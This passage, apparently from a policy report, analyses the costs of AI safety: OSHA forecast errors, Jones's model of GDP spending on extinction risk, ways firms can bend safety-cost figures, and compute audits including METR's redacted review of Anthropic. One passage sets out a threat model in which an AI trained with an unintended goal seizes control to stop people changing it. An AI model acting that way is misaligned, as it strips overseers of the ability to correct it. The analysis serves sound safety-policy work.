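The result also depends on how broadly an industry is defined. In a later round of the case over OSHA's lead limit, the D.C. Circuit (1991) accepted OSHA's findings for five industries but rejected its finding that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford the limit. If OSHA had been able to count them as part of a general metals industry, their difficulties would have barely affected the much larger total.

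OSHA helped weak firms without exempting them. It gave employers four years to comply with the dust limit if they supplied respirators in the meantime. It also set different limits for different work. The limit was 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air in yarn making, but 750 in weaving, where the health risk was lower and a tighter limit would have been harder to afford. People still feared at the time that small mills would struggle to raise the money and that business would shift to newer plants. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that the effects were modest. Some old mills did close, but the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard* argues that foreign competition would probably have closed them anyway. The project campaigns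 against exaggerated forecasts of regulatory costs, but its account fits the official review on this point.

### Predicted and actual costs

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the expected costs of several OSHA rules with what companies later spent. Three of its cases concern dangerous substances.

| Rule | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Actual as a share of predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
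| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | 23–28% |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | 30% |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | 13% |

Each row uses the dollars of a single year, which matters because inflation was high in this period. In the same dollars, the forecast for cotton dust was more than three times the actual cost. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, compares a forecast of $171 million a year with an actual cost of $83 million, which makes the forecast look only about twice as high. But the $171 million is in 1977 dollars and the $83 million is evidently the review's 1982 figure, and prices rose by about 60% between those years.

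OSHA's cost forecast for cotton was too high mainly because it assumed that mills would keep their old machines and add covers, ventilation and filters. Many mills instead rebuilt or replaced the machines, because foreign competitors were undercutting them. The new equipment ran faster, needed fewer workers and gave off less dust. For example, if fitting filters to an old machine costs $300,000 and only cleans the air, while a new machine costs $1 million and saves $900,000 in labour, the new machine meets the limit at a net cost of $100,000, a third of what OSHA would have forecast. OSHA had foreseen this possibility in its written analysis but left it out of the calculation. According to the review, a better forecast probably would not have changed the rule much.

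Industry representatives and OSHA's own consultant had said that the limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, was infeasible. They had not foreseen a new process for removing leftover gas from the plastic. It came onto the market within a year of the rule and helped the main producers comply within 18 months.

The lead smelters were closer to a failure, although they look like the greatest success in the table. They spent little because they didn't do most of the work needed to comply. In 1994 the air in most plants still contained more lead than even the old limit allowed, and companies relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing. A low actual cost counts as a success only if someone has checked that the firms complied.

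The rule worked in the cotton mills, where the share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%, according to the same review. The economist W. Kip Viscusi accepted that the rule had improved workers' health and had cost much less than expected (Viscusi 1985), but he judged that its costs were still far higher than the estimated value of the results. The limit may therefore have been affordable without being worth its cost, at least by the values economists then put on workers' health. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the law, OSHA could still impose it.

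### What carries over to AI

Forecasts for AI could easily repeat the mistake in the cotton forecast. OSHA estimated the cost of the dust limit by listing the equipment that mills would have to add to their existing machines. The best-known estimate for the AI Act is similarly based on the working methods of 2021. Companies that can choose how to meet a standard tend to find a cheaper way, as Anthropic did with its weapons filter. Dividing every forecast by three would still be a mistake. The review covered only a small selection of rules, and spending can also fall below a forecast because firms don't comply, as it did at the lead smelters.

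Judging the benefits will be much harder. OSHA's inspectors could measure the dust in a mill, and doctors could count the workers who fell ill. Many of the crashed Cobalts had recorded the position of the ignition key. Fraud on Meta's platforms can also be counted, at least partly, through victims' losses. But nobody can count the biological attacks that a filter has prevented, and an absence of attacks could mean either that the filter works or that the danger was always small. GM's case shows the risk of relying on whatever is easy to count, since warranty claims were the only benefit its engineers could put a figure on.

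AI also changes much faster than textile machinery. OSHA could give mills four years because it knew roughly what a mill would look like by then. An AI company releases several generations of models in that time, so a cost estimate can be out of date before the rule takes effect. In the mills, modernization happened to make the work safer. A newer AI model may be cheaper to run and easier to protect, but it may also be capable of more harm. Regulators therefore can't count on ordinary progress to cover the cost of safety, as it did with cotton.

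An AI model can also be easier or harder to repair than a car. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, without a per-user cost comparable to GM's $10 a car. But if it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies at any price.

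## What a whole economy could afford to spend on AI risk

OSHA had to show that the cotton industry could bear the cost of cleaner air. A whole economy can bear far more than one industry, and its accounts can include everyone in the country a catastrophe might kill. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the whole economy as his unit in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that AI development will go ahead and calculates what share of GDP the United States should spend each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

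### From Covid to $100,000 a person

During the Covid pandemic, Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cut back economic activity by about 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones treats this only as a suggestive benchmark, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The sacrifice also didn't eliminate the risk, since Covid still killed 1.3 million Americans.

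The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they write safety rules. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk of death, often about 1 in 10,000, or by observing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

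At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (1% of $10 million). This is more than a year's GDP per head, then about $85,000. But the $100,000 buys protection for the rest of a person's life, so it makes sense to spread the payment. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

All of this is what people would pay if the money were certain to remove the risk. In a similar analysis, *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025), finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even under AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. Neither figure shows how much risk the money would remove.

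### When spending nothing is best

Jones's model adds that missing part. Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it. Spending equal to one full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's worth removes half of what is left, and so on:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*n*

where *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. These are the baseline assumptions, and Jones varies all of them.

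The next step is to value the removable risk. A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left to live, worth $10 million. In ten years, the remaining 30 will be worth $7.5 million. Discounted slightly for the delay, that is about 120 times average annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of losing those years is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption, and the removable half of that risk is worth 0.6 years. Because the model treats consumption and GDP as equal, people would pay up to 60% of one year's GDP to remove it.

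In the model, the best amount to spend is zero if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. With the baseline values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the country should spend. The full solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If a year's GDP would eliminate 10% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the product falls to 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. Making the removable share of the risk a fifth as large has the same effect.

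More effective spending can also lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

### Ten million simulations

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, every value within a range being equally likely. The risk of extinction ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and effectiveness from 0% to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years.

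| Simulations | Average best share of GDP | Runs in which zero is best | Runs in which at least 1% is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| With some concern for future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| With a risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The main version counts only people alive today. The 8.1% is an average over runs with no spending and runs with enormous spending, so few runs come close to it. It also depends on the ranges chosen, such as 0% to 2% for the risk, and running the model 10 million times doesn't make those choices better supported.

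### Ten years of spending and one year of income

The 15.8% fails a simple cost-benefit check. It comes to about $4.9 trillion a year, or $49 trillion over ten years even if the economy doesn't grow. A 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die means 3.4 million deaths on average, so removing the whole risk would be worth $34 trillion at $10 million a life. By the model's formula, spending $49 trillion would remove only a third of the risk, a benefit worth about $11 trillion.

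The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts spending as a share of each year's GDP. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years instead of one removes about ten times as much risk and costs ten times as much, but the condition includes only the extra risk reduction. Jones used the same condition in slides for a July 2025 conference.

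If the cost also covers all ten years, the number of years cancels out. The condition becomes effectiveness × willingness to pay, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the baseline, so the country should spend nothing. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of a risk that people would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove entirely, so the benefit would be worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollars, which remove the most risk, would return only about 42 cents each. By a rough calculation, the correction would make zero the best amount to spend in more than three-quarters of the simulations instead of a third.

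Spending can still be justified under other assumptions. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, the first dollar returns about $4.20. If the risk is 1% but people also care about one future generation, which triples the stakes in Jones's version, the first dollar returns about $1.25.

A smaller programme can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it saved 100,000 American lives on average. To do so, it would have to lower each American's risk of death by 1 in 3,400, or about 3% of a 1% risk. A programme of 1% of GDP would have to remove about 9% of that risk. Neither programme would achieve the required reduction on the baseline assumptions, but those assumptions are guesses.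 The first $100 billion could easily do more than they imply if researchers have so far left cheap and useful work undone.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

So a lot depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, and 1% looks conservative compared with their answers. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10%.

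The survey answers may not deserve that much trust. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several reasons why people answer such questions badly, including overconfidence and sensitivity to wording. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who take the risk seriously, also find that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. Some surveys also ask about extinction together with a permanent loss of human control. People might survive a loss of control, so a model that multiplies the answer by the value of a life would count any survivors as dead.

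The economist Joshua Gans disputes the probability with a different argument. He argues that a superintelligent AI would kill people only if it thought they threatened its existence, and that people have little reason to threaten something so valuable to them. This covers only one route to disaster. Shulman and Thornley describe another, in which training gives an AI a goal its developers didn't intend, and the AI takes control because people would otherwise change that goal. Gans does take seriously the risk of malicious people using AI, and he thinks it will come first.

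### Can money buy the reduction?

Gans's stronger objection is that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right, research would reduce the risk very little, however large its budget. But the cost of slowing down could still be stated as a share of GDP, because the country would give up output, as it did during the pandemic.

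Gans's claim is too broad when applied to misuse, because a filter can block some requests for help with weapons without slowing research. It is more plausible for loss of control, where no method is known to work on AI far beyond human ability. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. In Jones's model, safety spending doesn't affect the pace of AI development, so apart from the money itself, GDP is the same however much the country spends on safety.

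Spending could also grow only so fast without waste. At $1 million a year for each researcher and their equipment, 1% of GDP would pay for 310,000 people. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, so most of those people would have to come from other work and learn the subject first. Until they did, much of a sudden increase would go to higher salaries for the few who already know it. Steady growth over several years would probably achieve more per dollar, unless the danger arrives before the new researchers are ready.

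### Asteroids and the value of everyone's life

The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to separate people, such as the risk of a car crash. Using it for extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. Extinction could be worse, because there would be no future generations. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, suggests the public might instead consider it less bad.

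Judith Chevalier used asteroid defense to estimate what Americans pay in practice to avoid extinction. In 2022, NASA tested a way of pushing an asteroid off course. Chevalier roughly estimates that this and related work halved the risk of a devastating impact, and she generously puts the cost at $3 billion. Over ten years, that lowers an American's risk of dying in such an impact by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives on average. The country therefore paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

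The asteroid figures are better evidence of what a government is likely to spend than of what it should spend, so they don't show that $0.75 million is the right value for a life. The government may be spending less than people want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. Voters also find very small probabilities hard to judge, and they will find AI even harder, because nobody can calculate its risk the way they can calculate an asteroid's from its orbit. The asteroid work may also have been unusually good value, in which case the price per life would be low even if the government valued lives more highly. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly more.

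A 1% risk is also a hundred times larger than the risks used to measure the value of a life. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk might not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, because the first $1,000 comes out of savings and the last $1,000 would come out of food and rent. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption reduces welfare more than the one before. This correction matters a lot for a budget of 15% of GDP but hardly at all for one of 0.3%.

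### One per cent of GDP in a firm's accounts

In an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion annualized. The table compares several budgets with both figures and gives the cost per American.

| Spending per year | Share of US GDP | Per American | Relative to Anthropic's revenue |
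| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0.003% | $3 | 1.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | $290 | 1.5 times |
| $310 billion | 1% | $910 | 4.6 times |
| $2.5 trillion, the simulations' average | 8.1% | $7,400 | 37 times |

A country can afford to spend 1% of its GDP on AI risk. Lashkari cites a 2023 estimate by Busch and Hsu that the United States already spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. Spending the same sum would bankrupt Anthropic within months, even if the company stopped paying for chips and staff. So when someone calls a safety programme affordable at 1% of GDP and a company calls it impossible, both can be right, unless the first person expects the company to pay.

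People can also make the opposite mistake and think a safety budget is large because it is large for one company. A company that spends $1 billion a year on safety has made a serious commitment by its own standards, but for the country this is $3 a person. Whether $1 billion is enough depends on the risk it has to reduce, not on the company's revenue.

### What a firm leaves out

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the standard example, because the factory saves money while its neighbours get ill. An AI catastrophe would have an extremely large externality, since most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that caused it.

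Suppose a safeguard would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that destroys a $1 trillion company and kills all 340 million Americans. To shareholders who look only at their investment, the safeguard is worth $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). To the country, valuing each life at $10 million, it is worth $3.4 trillion (0.1% × 340 million × $10 million). If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the company loses money by paying for it, although the benefit to the country is 170 times the cost. Counting the lives of even 100,000 shareholders would add only another $1 billion to its value to them.

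Competition makes this worse. Jones, like Amodei, sees a prisoner's dilemma among AI labs. Jones thinks each lab may keep racing partly because it believes it is at least safer than its rivals.

A country's accounts have the same gap on a larger scale. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States paid for the safeguard alone, about 96% of the lives it protected would be in other countries. Chevalier found this pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe pay for nearly everything. AI could be harder still, because if one country restrained its AI companies at great expense, others might take more risks to win the business those companies gave up.

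A safety measure that is too expensive for one country can therefore be worth buying if several countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley estimate, on cautious assumptions, that cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. At $1 trillion, that reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could split the bill so that each gained more than it paid.

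### Who should pay

The argument from externalities supports charging AI companies, because they create the risk and will otherwise ignore most of it. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make rapid development more expensive. But it would apply equally to all uses, so chips running a hospital's model for reading scans would be taxed at the same rate as chips used for an experiment on dangerous abilities.

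A tax on AI investment couldn't raise 1% of GDP. Lashkari puts that investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a 10% tax on all of it would bring in roughly $31 billion a year. Raising 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, would take a 100% tax, and companies would invest much less or move abroad. General taxation would have to fund most of a programme that size, which is reasonable if the whole population benefits.

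Public money is most clearly needed for research that any company can use. Suppose a new alignment method costs $1 billion to develop and would be worth $400 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $2 billion, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather the others paid. A company should, however, pay for the filters and tests for its own products, and pass on what it can of the cost to its customers. If the government paid, it would subsidise the riskiest products most, because they need the most protection.

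Public funding for research gives companies no reason to use the results. A lab could leave out a free alignment method because it makes the model slower. So the government would need rules or liability as well as a budget. Gan's simulated regulator doesn't need these because it controls the lab's computing power directly.

### A budget is not a shopping list

Shulman and Thornley worked in the opposite direction from Jones, adding up the prices of particular measures. Their list covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and costs less than $400 billion over ten years. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of that, or $1 billion a year. One per cent of GDP is 310 times that annual amount. Part of the gap may be that they listed only a few kinds of AI work and priced them before the industry's recent growth. But the larger figure is also an estimate of the most that protection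 might be worth, while theirs is the price of some of the protection available.

Their package passes a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions, with benefits of $646 billion, about 1.6 times its cost. That ratio is an average, so a measure that reduces risk only half as much per dollar as the rest would fail the test on its own. The authors think a more realistic estimate would put the benefits at over five times the cost, which would leave room for weaker measures. Like Jones, they base the assumed cut in risk on judgement, because nobody has measured it.

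The total a country could afford to spend doesn't show which programmes are worth funding. Imagine two research programmes that each cost $1 billion. One lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which saves 3,400 lives on average and is worth $34 billion. The other achieves nothing. A country that could afford to spend 1% of GDP could afford both, since each costs 0.003% of GDP.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers each American's risk of death by just 1 in 3.4 million. Supporters of almost any plausible idea could claim it would do that, and no experiment could detect whether it had. Funders have to rely on results they can observe, such as whether a filter resists attack or whether a test finds dangerous behaviour that researchers planted in a model, and then judge how much those results would matter in a real emergency.

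## How firms can bend the figures, and how outsiders can check them

A company may want the same safety cost to look large on one occasion and small on another. A high figure for safety research makes it seem responsible, and a high figure for compliance helps it argue against a new rule, but investors may prefer a low figure. The company can usually get the figure it wants without falsifying anything, by choosing the denominator, the dates or the labels.

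### Six ways to bend a safety figure

Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on compute. Half of that goes to R&D, including $120 million for safety research. Safety research then accounts for 4% of R&D compute, or 2% of all compute.

The lab can switch denominators. If it publishes the 2% figure one year and the 4% figure the next, its commitment appears to double although nothing has changed. It could also compare spending on safety research with the cost of the final training run alone. If that run takes 12% of R&D compute, or $360 million, the same safety spending equals a third of that amount.

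Picking a favourable period can inflate the safety share almost as effectively. If a lab's compute has grown fourfold since last year, when it spent only $750 million on R&D compute, dividing this year's safety research spending by last year's total gives 16%. Measuring during a quiet week between two training runs can also raise the share.

A lab can raise its reported safety spending by relabelling other work. Suppose it spends another $180 million of R&D compute on training models to follow instructions, which is partly product work. If the lab calls all of this safety research, safety's share rises from 4% to 10% without any new experiments.

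Shared costs are harder to judge because there is no single correct way to split them. Suppose a lab's safety team and product engineers both use a system that records what AI agents do, and it costs $50 million a year. A system for the engineers alone would cost $40 million, and one for the safety team alone $30 million. The share charged to safety should be at least $10 million, which the lab would save if only the engineers needed the system, and at most $30 million, the price of a separate system. The lab distorts the figure if it charges the whole $50 million to safety when complaining about a regulation, or nothing when reassuring investors.

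A cost can also leave the lab's accounts because someone else now bears it. Suppose the lab saves $2 million by dropping a second check on flagged requests, and the cruder filter then wrongly blocks 4 million more requests a year. If each blocked request costs a user a dollar, users lose $4 million. Replacing safety staff with contractors keeps the cost in the lab's accounts but moves it from the safety payroll to outside services, though the work may cost as much as before.

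Lastly, the lab can count the revenue that a safeguard loses but not the costs and harm it prevents. Suppose it bans fraudsters who pay it $30 million a year. It no longer spends $18 million on serving them and $4 million on handling complaints about them, so the ban costs it $8 million, not the $30 million it would report if it counted only lost revenue. If the fraudsters' victims would have lost $60 million, everyone except the fraudsters is $52 million better off in total.

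| Manoeuvre | Test that exposes it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching denominators | Get both amounts in dollars or chip-hours, and recalculate earlier shares the same way | Only possible. Anthropic has compared its filters' cost with several different totals, but it named them |
| Picking a period | Use the same dates for both amounts, and let an outsider choose them | Only possible. Anthropic's 6% covers one week, but nothing suggests it chose the week for the result |
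| Relabelling | Fix the definition in advance, then examine a random sample of projects | Documented. OpenAI told senators its 20% pledge was for AI safety in general, not only for aligning superintelligence |
| Charging shared costs to one purpose | Ask what the system would cost without the safety use, and check that all the charges add up to the actual bill | Only possible in AI companies' accounts. The €31 billion forecast for the AI Act did something similar by including work that firms already do |
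| Moving costs to others | Count everyone's time and money, including users' | Documented. Outsiders spent about 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filter for $55,000 in prizes |
| Ignoring avoided losses | Ask for the losses avoided over the same period, including other people's | Documented. Meta limited the revenue it could lose to fraud enforcement without counting victims' losses |

"Documented" means a company's choice had this effect, not that the company meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's testers, for example, were volunteers, and the company itself published their hours and prizes.

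### DeepSeek's training run and Google's median prompt

Even a carefully explained figure can mislead, because other people repeat it without the explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covered pretraining, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and the final training that turned it into a useful assistant. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excluded salaries, since it covered only chip time.

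Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with American companies' whole budgets. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute. If the share was the same at DeepSeek, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $46 million. A $1 million safety test would be 18% of the cost of the final run but 2% of the cost of the R&D compute.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth and colleagues estimated that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. This included the servers' ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rose, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the busy AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The researchers disclosed that they had left out model training, the outside networks that carry the answers, and users' own devices. The estimate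 also didn't cover images or video.

They used the median, the prompt in the middle when all prompts are ranked by energy use, because a few very demanding prompts distorted the average. The median shows roughly how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but it is a poor guide to total energy use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 24, the median is 0.24 but the average is about 0.48. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about half the energy.

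A company could make a safety filter look almost free by reporting only what it adds to the cost of the median query. Anthropic's two-stage 2026 filter adds almost nothing to that query, but the company published the average, which is the right figure for calculating the total cost.

### Logging every job

Most of the tests in the table require a company's internal records. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step routine for checking one kind, records of compute use.

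The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also links to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's query, it links to the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep one.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more work per hour than an old one. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from the R&D it classed as non-capability. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

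Dean and Larsen give two invented examples of such disclosures, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer queries that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer queries | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and other misuse monitors | 4% | 11% |
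| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Publishing every two weeks makes it harder to pick a favourable period, and reporting filters on their own line prevents a company from adding them to its research figure. The random sample helps detect relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category went to capability work, the chance that 30 random projects would include none of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a single disclosure could easily miss it. Readers would also have to recognise any capability work in the sample from the company's own descriptions.

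Dean and Larsen count work that helps both safety and capability as capability work. The invented lab therefore could not raise its safety share to 10% by including its $180 million of instruction training. The rule suits their aim of slowing capability research, since a company can't escape a limit by pointing to a safety benefit. But it also gives a company under such a limit a reason to cut some of its most useful safety work, because teaching a model to behave well often makes it more capable too.

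Non-capability R&D also includes work that isn't safety research. A study of which screen layout customers prefer might affect neither safety nor capability, but it would still belong in that 4%. Anyone auditing safety spending therefore needs a separate label for safety.

### Wrong labels and hidden chips

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways a company can defeat the audit. It can persuade the auditors to accept a false account of the compute they can see, or it can use compute they can't see. For example, a lab could have another company's model do some of its research, or run its own research through what looks like an ordinary customer account.

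Dean and Larsen worry most about two of these problems, misclassified work and external compute, partly because they can arise without outright lying. A research manager who wants more chips has an incentive to describe a doubtful project as safety work, and the chief executive may never hear of it. Dean and Larsen propose that each company state explicitly that it does neither. The statement would appear first in the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings, where a false statement carries more legal risk. The penalty for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so the move to financial filings matters a lot for the largest companies.

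They don't think the basic scheme is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. They published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Their summary of the estimate gives no denominator for the 6%. Whether the audit could confirm a figure like Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute depends on which denominator is used. The table again assumes that R&D is half of all compute.

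| If the error is 6% of | Safety's true share of R&D compute could be |
| --- | --- |
| All compute | 0% to 18% |
| R&D compute | 0% to 12% |
| The safety compute itself | 5.6% to 6.4% |

The error is most likely a share of all compute, because the scheme is meant to account for all of it. On Anthropic's third-quarter bill of nearly $10 billion, an error of that size would be about $600 million, twice the $300 million estimated earlier for all its safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company at full speed, the error would be larger than the 4% for non-capability R&D.

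The same error matters much less when checking capability research. Dean and Larsen consider a limit of 15% of compute. A company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is over the limit but far below the 66% in the full-speed example. Outsiders could therefore use the scheme to detect a large slowdown, but not to tell whether a company uses 1% or 3% of its compute for safety.

An auditor who only wants to check a safety claim has an easier job, because the company can hand over a list of its safety projects and the auditor can examine those instead of searching everything else for hidden capability work. Suppose the auditor confirms that safety research used 3 of the 100 units of compute reported, but the company has hidden another 6. Safety's true share is 3/106, or 2.8%, instead of 3%. Once the numerator has been checked, hidden compute hardly changes a small share. The remaining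 difficulty is deciding which projects count as safety research.

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Outsiders already have some of the access that such an audit would need. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team from METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company showed the team internal benchmark scores, forecasts and data on training compute, and let them interview staff, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

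METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions publicly, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended on the redacted material, but readers have to trust METR about what that material shows.

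The team also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site. If so, the assessment did nothing to confirm the 6%.

When Anthropic published its compute figures in September, it announced that outside evaluators would monitor metrics of this kind, so a later check is possible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's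 offices, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. But the company gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish in full, so the evaluators may be able to check the split but not be free to publish the evidence.

METR's earlier work shows why outside review is useful. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. None of these figures is a safety cost, but a company could present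 one in the same way, for example by describing a cost of 4.9% as "below 5%".

The evaluators' independence has limits too. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, which left METR in a weaker position than an outsider who can publish without permission. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

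Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could presumably keep that promise by having someone test its models, without letting anyone examine its safety budget. The new auditors will be able to check an affordability claim only if their instructions cover accounts and compute logs.

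Outsiders will also need clear claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standard claims about it that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Safety costs are easier to check, since chip-hours and salaries can be counted. But until companies share a definition of safety work, two that each report a safety cost of 6% may mean different things.

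### Secrecy, audit bills and wasted money

Companies have a real reason to keep some of this information secret, because a rival that knew how much compute each project used could see which research directions looked promising. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

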